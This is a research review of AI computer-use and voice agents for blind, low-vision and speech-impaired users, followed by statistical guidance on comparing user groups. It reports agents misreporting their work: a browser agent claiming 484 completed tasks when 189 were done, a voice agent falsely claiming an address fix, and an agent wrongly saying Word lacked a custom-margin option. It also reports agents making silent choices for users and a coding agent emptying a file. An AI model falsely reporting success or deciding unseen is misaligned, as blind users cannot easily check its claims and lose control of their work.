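The best evidence on everyday use comes from a diary study by Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), *Are We There Yet?*. Eight blind people used a computer-use agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. Most such agents are designed for users who watch the screen, so the researchers built a layer called OLLA, which opens with a keyboard shortcut and gives audio feedback after each action. The underlying model was the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

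The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 applications, most often Word and Excel. Four raters did each task themselves to find the shortest route, then judged the agent's attempts. GPT-5 completed 661 commands (52.5%), partly completed 431 (34.3%) and failed at 166 (13.2%). Four other models had success rates between 37.9% and 48.5% on the same commands.

In the partly completed attempts, GPT-5 completed 68% of the required steps on average, but partial completion may be of little use to a blind person. When asked for Arial at size 14, agents sometimes changed the font but not the size. A sighted user may see this at once, while a screen-reader user has to check the formatting to find out which change was made. In one Excel attempt, the agent created the requested sheet, failed to detect that it had finished, and kept creating more.

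The table shows the main types of failure among GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts. One attempt can contain several.

| What went wrong | Example | Share of unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The action didn't match what was on the screen | Looking for "Protect Document" under the wrong tab | 24.6% |
| The agent missed an option behind another menu or dialog | Stopping at the edge of Word's table grid when asked for 15 by 15 cells | 21.4% |
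| It followed a familiar procedure instead of the screen | Using Word's steps in OneNote | 17.1% |
| It chose a default over the option requested | Inserting a flat pie chart instead of a 3D one | 11.4% |
| It lost track of what had happened earlier | Failing to return to the previous sheet in Excel | 10.2% |
| It didn't carry the task from one application to another | Copying a chart in Excel but not pasting it into Word | 7.4% |

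None of these failures has much to do with blindness. A sighted person who asked for a 15-by-15 table would presumably get the same result. But the study had no sighted participants, so the 52.5% success rate is not evidence of a gap between this group and sighted users. Sighted people might word their commands differently or use other applications, and GPT-5's success rate varied by application, from 35% in OneNote to 65% in Calculator. The study's narrow confidence interval, 49.8% to 55.3%, treats the commands as independent, although they came from only eight people.

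The rate also covers only the tasks that participants chose to give the agent. Some said in interviews that they kept it away from banking, passwords and personal documents. Some stopped giving it kinds of tasks it had repeatedly failed at. For instance, after trouble with advanced formatting in Word, they avoided similar editing in OneNote.

Avoidance like this can raise the success rate without any improvement in the agent. Suppose a person makes 50 simple requests, of which 90% succeed, and 50 formatting requests, of which 30% succeed. The overall rate is 60%. If the person drops 40 of the formatting requests, the rate rises to 80%, but the person now does more of the work alone. Conversely, the study may have included tasks that participants would not normally delegate, because the researchers encouraged them to give at least 10 commands a day. A diary that also asked which tasks people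 had considered delegating but kept for themselves would help to show the size of both effects.

Current agents would probably do better than GPT-5 did, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results in *cua-speedrun*. But that test did not use blind people's own requests, and nobody appears to have repeated the diary study with a newer model.

### Can the agent work through assistive technology?

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 tasks on Windows, such as adding a frying pan to an online shopping cart or making a bar chart from a spreadsheet. The researchers then gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under three conditions.

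| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99.1% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision participants | 84.6% | 211 seconds |
| Claude, with mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Claude, with keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Claude, with a magnified view | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

No users took part in the tests behind the last three rows, so the figures are not success rates for sighted, blind and low-vision users. The researchers tested the agent without restrictions, with its mouse disabled, and with its view enlarged to 150%, which let it see only part of the screen at a time. A blind person who hands over a whole task doesn't need the agent to work under either restriction, so the relevant figure for that person is the unrestricted rate, 78.3%.

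The keyboard-only condition doesn't simulate a screen-reader user either, because the agent could still see the whole screen. A screen reader was running, but the agent couldn't use its output, which blind people rely on when they work without a mouse. The blind participants' success rate shows that most of the tasks are possible with a keyboard. The clearest exception was recording a selected area of the screen, which all eight sighted participants did by dragging the mouse and none of the blind or low-vision participants managed.

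The restrictions matter when the person and the agent share the work. An agent that teaches someone a task has to teach steps that work from the keyboard, and one that hands over halfway has to leave the keyboard focus in a sensible place. After a dialog opened, the keyboard-only agent often kept sending keystrokes to the wrong application. With the magnified view, the control the agent needed was often just out of view, and the agent couldn't work out which way to move. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 20% to zero under both restrictions. It chose click positions as though looking at the full screen, so its clicks landed in the wrong place.

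Claude's three percentages correspond to 47, 25 and 17 tasks. The drop from 47 is too large to be due to chance, particularly since the restricted agents were allowed twice as many steps. The difference between 25 and 17 could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that magnification is harder for an agent than working without a mouse.

With its normal controls, Claude succeeded slightly less often than the blind and low-vision participants did by themselves, and it took longer. It may still be useful to them, because waiting five minutes for an agent may be less tiring than three and a half minutes of keystrokes, and the agent may succeed at tasks that the person can't do. The overall rates don't show how often the agent succeeds at such tasks, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues have released their recordings, so other researchers could compare the results task by task.

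The two studies also report very different results for similar models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version, completed only 48.5% of the commands from the diary study. The instructions in the 60-task test name the file, the application and the result, whereas the diary commands were often a few words long. The software around the models also differed. Whatever the cause, a high score on carefully written tasks is weak evidence that an agent will handle a blind person's own requests as well.

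### The margin setting that the agent couldn't find

One failure from the diary study shows why a wrong answer can harm a blind user more than a sighted one. Word's Margins menu offers presets such as Narrow and also leads to a dialog where the user can type exact measurements. Agents could set the margins to Narrow, but when asked for a custom margin, the agent didn't find the dialog and reported that Word had no matching option.

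A sighted user could open the menu and see the custom option within seconds. A screen-reader user must first suspect that the agent is wrong, then reach the right tab, open the menu and listen to the items one by one. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar problem, based on interviews with 14 blind people about chatbots and online forums. When a chatbot invented a menu path, sighted users could often see that it wasn't there, but blind users had to search the interface with a screen reader to find out. One participant said, "I can't just, you know, glance and check if it worked."

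A false report that something doesn't exist may be even harder to catch than an invented path. An invented path fails when the user tries it, but a user who is told that an option doesn't exist has nothing to try. Reports that something doesn't exist are also sometimes true. In an earlier field study (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Morae*), about 5% of blind and low-vision users' requests were for things the website or application couldn't do. Blind users also sometimes treat AI systems as more reliable than they are, according to research cited in *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026).

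The blind and low-vision people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) found AI output easiest to check when they already knew the subject. A user who has set custom margins in Word before will probably dispute the agent's report, but a user new to Word, who may need the agent more, is more likely to accept it and settle for the Narrow preset.

That person might not count the attempt as a failure by the agent, because Word seems to be at fault. A tester who relied on users' judgements would then miss the failure. This is a reason to consider separately, as *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) does, whether an answer seems helpful, whether it is correct and how easily the user can check it.

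Agents asked to set custom margins also sometimes applied the Normal or Narrow preset instead. This does change the document, so a sighted user may notice that the text is in the wrong place, but a blind user who hears that the task is complete has no such cue.

### Can the person follow the agent and correct it?

In Peng and colleagues' field study, four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent based on GPT-4 for a week. The agent reported that it had completed 484 tasks, but the researchers judged that it had completed only 189 of them.

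The other 295 fell into three groups. In 113, the agent did the task wrong. In 107, the user had left something out, such as a travel date, and the agent kept a default value or left the field empty. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several that were equally cheap but had different flavours and ratings.

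That last case may not be a failure, because the user did get the cheapest water. If all 75 such cases counted as successes, the share of accurate reports would rise from 39% to 55%. But a sighted shopper would probably have seen the other flavours on the page. When the researchers reviewed some of the ambiguous tasks with participants, in 95% of cases the participants had not realised there was a choice. The interviews covered only a few tasks per person, so the exact figure means little, but the agent was clearly making decisions its users didn't know about.

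Peng and colleagues then built an agent, Morae, that pauses when it detects such a choice and presents the options in a form screen readers can read. It also plays a sound for each action. Ten blind or low-vision people tried it on nine tasks and compared it with OpenAI's Operator, a leading agent in early 2025. They completed 5.5 tasks on average with Morae and 3.9 with Operator. Tasks took longer with Morae (129 seconds each, compared with 87), mainly because people made choices that Operator had made for them.

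In tests without users, the two agents had performed almost equally. Morae succeeded on 55.2% of 256 tasks and Operator on 53.1%. In the user study, the rates were about 61% and 43%, so Morae's lead grew from 2 percentage points to 18. The user study was small, its nine tasks may have suited Morae, and Morae's developers ran it. Still, the tests without users were a poor guide to how much the agents' performance would differ for blind people.

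Operator's problem was partly that it displayed its work as a stream of screenshots, which a screen reader can't read. Participants rated their awareness of its results at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for Morae. One participant often felt unsure whether Operator had made the requested changes to a calendar.

Pausing also has a drawback, because each unnecessary question gives screen-reader users more text to listen to. In the tests without users, about 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early. At 30% of the points where it should have paused, it paused too late or not at all. One participant was happy to let the agent carry on and suggested letting users set how often it stops.

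To measure how well blind and low-vision users catch and correct an agent's mistakes, a tester could include some attempts in which the agent makes a known mistake but reports success. The tester would record the share of mistakes users notice, how long they take to find them, and how often they manage to undo them. Running the same test with sighted users would show whether the two groups differ in detecting errors, even when the agent's success rate is the same for both.

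### Measuring the person and the AI system together

*From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, a system that tells screen-reader users which keys to press, one step at a time, instead of carrying out tasks for them. It uses a screenshot, the position of the keyboard focus and software manuals. If the user gets stuck, it can also check which keys they pressed and what the screen reader said.

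Twelve blind people tried unfamiliar tasks in either Word or Excel. Each had 20 minutes for two tasks with AskEase, the researchers' own tool, and 20 minutes for two similar tasks with their usual tools, mostly chatbots and search engines. On average, they completed 1.5 of the two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools. Nine people did better with AskEase, two did equally well with both and one did worse. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase. They knew whose tool it was, which may have affected these ratings but is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in completed tasks.

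Testing the AI system alone would have missed this benefit, because AskEase doesn't complete tasks by itself. Testing only whether its instructions are correct wouldn't be enough either. One participant was unsure whether to press the keys in a shortcut together or one after another, so even a correct instruction could fail. Another wanted seven-digit numbers with leading zeros and asked how to make them all "start with 0", which AskEase interpreted as adding a single zero to each. In both cases, the result depended on how the user or the system interpreted the other's words.

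Two of the researchers had earlier followed AskEase's instructions with the display turned off and completed 43 of 45 tasks. The blind participants completed 18 of 24. The tasks and time limits were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the researchers' results can't replace testing with blind users, because the researchers knew how their system worked and could ask it clear questions.

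The participant who did worse with AskEase was a programmer who usually used a coding agent. The agent finished both Excel tasks in under eight minutes without him having to open Excel, while with AskEase he completed one task in 20 minutes. But at one point the coding agent emptied the Excel file, and he had to copy the file by hand before he could continue. The coding agent was faster for him but riskier, and someone without the skills to recover might have lost the data.

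A comparison of agents for blind users should therefore include what the person and the agent each achieve alone, what they achieve together, and any damage the person had to repair. Several participants in the diary study wanted help understanding a menu or getting unstuck, not an agent that takes over, and a success rate for fully automated tasks doesn't measure that kind of help.

### Low vision, motor disabilities and cognitive disabilities

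There is much less evidence about people with low vision who use magnifiers. The diary study excluded them, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had only one participant who used a magnifier as well as a screen reader. The 28.3% success rate with a magnified view was an agent's, so it isn't evidence about these users.

No published study appears to have measured how often agents complete tasks for people with motor or cognitive disabilities. The closest studies examine attitudes or other kinds of system. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) showed storyboards of possible agents to 34 adults, some with cognitive impairment, but did not test a working agent. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) covers 45 people with cognitive impairment who used conversational health tools, such as memory training and medical question answering; caregivers represented 14 of them. *I Don't Trust it,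 but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups in which 20 people with a range of disabilities discussed trust and privacy in generative AI.

Results from blind users can't show how well agents work for people with other disabilities, because the same failure causes different difficulties. Some people with motor disabilities control a computer with a single switch, pressing it when the item they want is highlighted. They might see at once that the agent had set the wrong margin but need several minutes to correct it. A person with a memory impairment might correct it easily but no longer remember what they had asked for when the agent pauses with a question. Some motor conditions also affect speech, which can make it harder to use an agent that takes spoken requests.

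## How do accents and speech impairments affect voice agents?

A voice agent takes spoken requests, often over the phone, so it can mishear the user as well as fail in all the ways a text agent can. Some voice agents chain three programs: a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model decides what to do, and a third program speaks the reply. Others use a single model that takes in sound directly and answers in speech.

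### How one letter can end a task

In this invented example, Jo Marsh phones a shop to change an order. The agent has to find Jo's account by email address before it can do anything else. Jo spells out the first part of the address, "jmarsh", and the agent mishears one letter.

| Stage | Heard correctly | One letter misheard |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised words | "j, m, a, r, s, h" | "j, n, a, r, s, h" |
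| Tool argument | jmarsh | jnarsh |
| Result of the search | Account found | No such customer |
| End state | Order changed | Order unchanged |

The usual measure of speech recognition barely registers this mistake:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

If Jo says 200 words during the call and the agent gets everything right except the letter, the word error rate is 0.5%. A recogniser that transcribed the letter correctly but left out ten "ums" would have a rate of 5%, but Jo's order would have gone through.

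*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 50 computer tasks and compared ten ways of delivering the instructions, most of them through synthetic speech and a recogniser. Transcription accuracy, measured by word error rate, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the agent's score. The correlation was 0.47 for a measure of whether the details the grader needed had survived. Neither correlation is high, partly because the agent often failed even with written instructions.

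Names, codes and dates are the most important details for a voice agent to transcribe correctly. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested only seven agents built as chains of programs, but those that transcribed more of these details correctly also completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.93).

Voice agents still have difficulty recording details such as names and email addresses exactly. In *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), simulated callers gave agents names, addresses, codes and other facts. The agents recorded an email address correctly under all three test conditions (normal, noisy and with interruptions) only 8% of the time. A text agent passed all 200 tasks.

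### What speech benchmarks leave unverified

A misheard word doesn't always lead to a wrong action. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, give the example of a user who wants a package sent to fifteen Oak Street. If the agent hears "fifty" and places the order, the package goes to the wrong house. If it asks for the number again, it may get the order right, at the cost of an extra question. Their overview lists what each kind of benchmark leaves open:

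| What the benchmark tests | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|
| Sound quality, recognition or who is speaking | Whether the agent completes tasks |
| Quality of answers | Whether the agent takes the right action |
| Choice of tools and arguments | Whether the tool calls work and complete the task |
| Turn-taking and timing | Whether the timing holds up when real services are slow or fail |
| Clarifying questions or corrected transcripts | Whether the correction leads to a completed task |
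| Task completion | Whether the result applies to other tasks, sound conditions and conversations |

As with text agents, a correct end state can hide a mistake. If the agent mistakenly sends an order to number fifty, then cancels it and reorders correctly, Ivry and colleagues count the goal as reached but the task as failed.

### Recognition differs by dialect and accent

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognisers made more errors with Black Americans than with White Americans, as described in the review *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025). Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that such errors made African American users feel like outsiders. Some people may stop using a voice agent for this reason, and the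 failures they would have had are then missing from its usage data.

More recent measurements also show large gaps. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between patients and nurses at home. One of Amazon's speech recognisers had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested recognisers on 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents. Even models with good average results had a large gap between the accents they recognised best and worst.

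Speech can cause errors that writing does not. For example, some speakers of African American English shorten groups of consonants at the ends of words, which usually doesn't show in their spelling. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) uses recorded interviews to separate the effects of grammar and pronunciation.

These results all measure speech recognition. A 17-point gap in word error rate could produce a much larger or smaller gap in task completion rates, depending on which words the recogniser gets wrong and whether the agent checks them.

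### The accent test in τ-Voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured whether voice agents completed tasks. The researchers turned 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from the successor to *τ-bench* into phone calls. GPT-4.1 wrote the caller's lines, and a speech program spoke them in one of seven voices.

In the clean condition, callers had American accents and no background noise. The realistic condition added other accents, traffic or chatter, barking dogs, gaps in the sound, coughs and interruptions. Voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, succeeded on 31% to 51% of tasks in the clean condition and 26% to 38% in the realistic one. GPT-5 succeeded on 85% using text instead of voice.

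On the 114 shop tasks, Ray and colleagues also added one difficulty at a time:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% |

The accented voices lowered success by 18 points for xAI, 11 for OpenAI and 1 for Google. A company's choice among these models could therefore matter a lot to callers with accents.

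However, the 11-point figure is uncertain. With 114 tasks, two single runs can differ by about 12 points by chance if treated as independent. OpenAI's model scored 71% in one clean run, and the average over two runs implies about 64% in the other. xAI's 18-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, but its model did 9 points better with all the difficulties present than with accents alone. Unless noise and interruptions help, that difference shows how much the results vary.

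Two raters examined 91 failed calls. The main obstacle was identifying the customer, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. But the raters attributed slightly more failures to the agents' reasoning (29) than to transcription (26).

In one call, a simulated customer named Mei Patel wanted to correct her address and exchange a jigsaw puzzle. The agent first searched for an email address she had never given, then found her account using her postcode and the name she spelled out. It made only one of the four required changes. It wrongly claimed to have corrected the address on her orders and never exchanged the puzzle, so better speech recognition alone would not have completed the task.

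### Do synthetic accents represent real speakers?

The voices in the accent test in *τ-Voice* differ in more than accent, so the test is not good evidence about real speakers. The five voices are an American woman in her eighties and callers from Bangladesh, China, Senegal and India. The instructions for the Bangladeshi caller ask for slow, distracted speech that sounds far away, and the Senegalese caller is hurried and slightly annoyed. Age, mood, pace or sound quality could account for some of the 18-point drop. Ray and colleagues call the accent results "indicative rather than definitive".

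Bogavelli and colleagues criticised this mixture and ran a more controlled test. They gave 12 agents the same 90 tasks, five times each in a standard voice and three times each in a French-accented one. The accented voice lowered task completion by an average of 10 points for the seven agents built as chains of programs. None of the three agents that used a single speech model lost a significant amount of accuracy.

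There were exceptions to this pattern, so it doesn't clearly show that developers should avoid separate recognisers. One of the chains lost almost nothing. Another agent, in which a Gemini model listened directly to the sound and a separate program spoke its replies, lost 15 points. All three models in *τ-Voice*, including xAI's, also take in sound directly.

The effects of accent and noise can also add up. One chain, which used GPT-5.4, lost 14 points with the French accent, 20 with coffee-shop noise and 31 with both. Testing accents only in a quiet room would underestimate the problem for people who call from a busy place. Even in this test, the accented and standard speech used different voices, so other differences between the voices may explain part of the loss.

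Ray and Barres tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, with five caller voices. The gap between the voices each agent handled best and worst was 27 points for GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting, 28 for Gemini and 15 for Grok. Choosing the best and worst of five voices exaggerates the gap, though. With about 40 calls per voice, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 18 points if all the voices were equally easy. Grok's gap is therefore no evidence of a difference between voices, and the true gaps for the other two are probably smaller than measured.

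None of the agents checked details more often with the voice it handled worst, although they checked more often when a name or code was difficult. Ray and Barres then instructed the agents to ask for spellings, read details back, correct mistakes and get confirmation. These instructions raised success by 14 to 31 points under all three conditions and added 21 to 28 seconds per call. Ray and Barres did not report whether the instructions narrowed the gap between voices, and they state that their simulated calls are not evidence about demographic groups.

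Recordings of people avoid the problems of invented voices. Chiba and colleagues had 98 people record instructions for 351 desktop tasks. An agent built on Gemini succeeded on 61.8% of the tasks with written instructions and 55% to 59% with the recordings, depending on how it processed the speech. The study did not compare accents, but its method could be used to do so if enough speakers of each accent recorded the same instructions. *Audio2Tool* (2026) instead clones voices from recordings of real speakers with various accents.

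When a voice agent mishears a person, they may slow down, choose another word or hang up, but a recording can't respond. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) recommends varying accent while keeping the task fixed. Testing recovery from mistakes as well would require speakers of each accent to do those tasks in live calls.

### Stuttering and dysarthria

People who stutter may repeat or stretch sounds, or be unable to produce a sound for several seconds. An agent could mistake that silence for the end of a request and interrupt or act on half a sentence. Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and stroke, and it can make individual sounds hard to recognise.

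The closest evidence on task completion is about ordinary hesitation. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 12 people making 100 requests with natural pauses, false starts and corrections. GPT-Realtime succeeded on 60% of all requests and 56% of those with pauses. Grok succeeded on 43% and 33%. Judging by the percentages, only about 18 requests had pauses, so these differences could be due to chance.

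Another agent, Ultravox, started talking before the speaker had finished in 48% of its turns. Interruptions this frequent might be particularly disruptive for someone who stutters. However, the success rates cannot be applied to people who stutter, because a severe block is longer and less predictable than an ordinary pause.

The evidence on dysarthria is mainly about speech recognition. According to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), recognisers routinely have word error rates below 5% on typical speech but do so much worse on dysarthric speech that voice interfaces often become unusable. The study raises the possibility that newer models could use context to work out unclear words. That might help with a request like "turn on the kitchen light", where few alternatives would make sense, but it would help much less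 with a spelled-out email address, because the other letters give little indication of the missing one.

Some tools try to repair speech before another system processes it. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) does this for people who stutter by generating a smoother version in a copy of the speaker's voice. Participants gave the repaired speech an average of 4.5 for naturalness, although seven felt that it lacked warmth or didn't fully resemble the speaker. These ratings don't show whether an agent would complete more tasks. A repair tool could make things worse if it produced fluent speech with the wrong name, because the agent would be less likely to ask again.

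A study could measure the effect on task completion by assigning tasks to people who stutter, people with dysarthria and people with typical speech. It should also record how often the agent interrupts and how many times people have to repeat themselves. It should separate results for dysarthria by severity, since an average could hide people for whom the agent hardly works. Participants should try the tasks by typing or touch as well, where they can. If someone succeeds by typing but not by voice, the company can help that person immediately by offering both. But a text option may not help people with dysarthria who also have difficulty using their hands.

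## How many people, tasks and runs does a comparison need?

Telling a 50% success rate from a 40% one takes about 385 independent attempts per group, and more if each person makes several attempts. Most studies that compare user groups are smaller than that, so they can reliably detect only large gaps.

### A sample-size calculation

A tester first chooses two numbers. The significance level is the chance of declaring a gap when none exists, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap of a certain size if it does exist, usually 80%. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the calculation is:

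attempts per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is for a 5% significance level and 0.84 is for 80% power. For rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 attempts per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 attempts per group, roughly four times as many. The same rule applies to repeated runs of a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement in an agent takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

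The formula assumes that every attempt is independent, but one person's attempts tend to have similar results. Somebody who explains things clearly will probably do better than average on every task. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between their results is ρ, the tester has to multiply the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four tasks per person and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.3, so the study needs about 500 attempts per group, or 125 people. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and a pilot study can provide a better figure.

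### What the dialect study could detect

Seshadri and colleagues had about 40 people in most of their groups, and each person did four tasks. If the correlation between attempts by the same person is 0.1, those 160 attempts give about as much information as 123 independent ones, which is enough to reliably detect gaps of about 18 points. The intervals below also assume a correlation of 0.1.

| Age | People (Standard American English, AAVE) | Measured gap | Approximate 95% interval |
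|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 40, 40 | 8.2 points | −4 to 21 |
| 35–54 | 40, 40 | 12.3 points | 0 to 25 |
| 55 and over | 40, 22 | 18.7 points | 4 to 33 |
| All ages | 120, 102 | 11.2 points | 4 to 19 |

These intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because this rough calculation ignores task difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues accounted for it, which removes some of the noise, and found stronger evidence of a gap in the two older bands (p = 0.01 and p = 0.001). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Still, the table shows that the study can establish little about any single age band.

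Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the gap. Suppose the true gap between two groups of 40 people is 10 points. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is about 6.3 points. To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 12.4 points, so a study can detect this 10-point gap only by overestimating it. About 35% of such studies would find a significant gap, and their average estimate would be about 17 points. If the true gap were 5 points, the significant estimates would average about 15 points, three times the true gap.

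*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a paper on health data, similarly warns that estimating each group separately can exaggerate differences between small groups. The 18.7-point gap among the oldest participants is the largest of the three and comes from the smallest group, so the true gap at that age is probably smaller. The 11.2-point gap for all ages is safer to quote.

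### More runs cannot replace more tasks

Testers can repeat a task with a simulated user as often as they like, so it's tempting to make up for a small set of tasks by running each one many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why this soon stops helping. With n tasks and K runs of each:

variance of the success rate = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance / K) / n

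The variance is the square of the standard error. Extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance, while extra tasks reduce both parts. The table shows what happens if the agent's success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
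| 10 | 40 | 400 | 9.4 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 9.1 points |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using every available task before adding runs. However, it also gives a simpler formula for the standard error that treats all runs as independent. That formula would give 2.5 points for each of the first three rows, which is far too small for ten tasks. Testers still need some repeated runs, because measuring all-of-3 success takes at least three runs of each task.

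Whether the variance between tasks matters depends on the question. The US standards agency NIST published a guide to statistical models for AI evaluation in February 2026. According to NIST's *New Report*, the guide distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. With enough runs, a tester can learn an agent's success rate on ten particular tasks almost exactly and still know little about its success rate on an eleventh. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

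The number of people sets a similar limit. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts by the same person, 40 people can't provide more information than 400 independent attempts, however many tasks they do. Adding people also can't make up for having too few tasks. If the dialect gap had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the average over 18 tasks would estimate the gap for shop tasks in general with a standard error of 15 / √18, or about 3.5 points, even with unlimited participants.

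### When 1,258 commands come from eight people

The published interval for GPT-5's 52.5% success rate in the diary study treats the 1,258 commands as independent, although they came from eight blind people, who gave an average of about 157 each. The table shows how the interval widens if results from the same person are even slightly correlated, assuming everyone gave the same number of commands.

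| Correlation between one person's attempts | Equivalent number of independent attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,258 | 50% to 55% |
| 0.02 | 305 | 47% to 58% |
| 0.05 | 143 | 44% to 61% |
| 0.1 | 76 | 41% to 64% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because eight people are too few to estimate precisely how much people differ. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.36, which makes each interval about 20% wider. Some commands also repeat the same task with different details. Kodandaram and colleagues sorted the commands into 304 distinct tasks, counting inserting a 4-by-4 table and inserting a 15-by-15 table as the same task.

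The remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which treat all attempts by one person (or at one task) as related. One mathematics test that Miller examined consists of 250 problems translated into several languages, making 2,500 questions in total. The standard error of a model's average score was 0.86 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.62 points with clustering. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error. The mistake appears to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

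### Comparing the same task in two conditions

Although repeating tasks makes an average less certain than it looks, itMakes comparisons more precise. When an agent attempts the same task with two wordings or in two languages, the task's difficulty affects both results and largely cancels out. The tester can then analyse the difference on each task instead of comparing two overall rates.

McNemar's test compares two wordings of the same tasks when each task has a single pass-or-fail result per wording. It ignores tasks that passed with both wordings or failed with both, because they give no evidence about which wording is better. If wording makes no difference, each remaining task is equally likely to have passed with either one.

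In this invented example, an agent answers 400 questions with plain and indirect wording:

| | Passes with indirect wording | Fails with indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with plain wording | 354 | 17 |
| Fails with plain wording | 4 | 25 |

The success rate falls from 92.8% to 89.5%. Results changed on only 21 questions, and 17 of those got worse. Flipping a fair coin 21 times would give a split at least this uneven in 0.7% of cases, so p = 0.007. Chen and colleagues reported almost the same loss and the same p-value for indirect wording on their email questions. If the tester had used a separate set of 400 questions for each wording, the same two success rates would have given a p-value of about 0.1, which is not significant. Matching the paired comparison's precision without pairing would take about three times as many questions per wording.

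McNemar's test doesn't suit tasks with several runs, because a task's average score can then be a fraction. Chen and colleagues instead used a paired bootstrap. For each task, they averaged the three runs per wording and subtracted one average from the other. They then drew a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculated the mean difference. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Drawing whole tasks keeps each task's runs together, so the bootstrap doesn't treat them as independent. But a bootstrap over 50 conversations draws only from those 50, so it can't reveal kinds of conversation that the benchmark leaves out.

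Repeated runs can make a paired comparison considerably more sensitive, but only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but by the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

Pairing is harder when the groups consist of different people, because no participant can attempt a task once as a speaker of each dialect. If both groups do the same tasks, the analysis can compare them within each task, which removes differences in difficulty but not differences between people. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so it doesn't solve the problem of many commands coming from a few people.

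### Testing many gaps at once

Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons with the original wording, and 16 were significant. Chance alone would produce about two (0.05 × 42 = 2.1), so most of the 16 are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones. If wording never mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴², or 88%.

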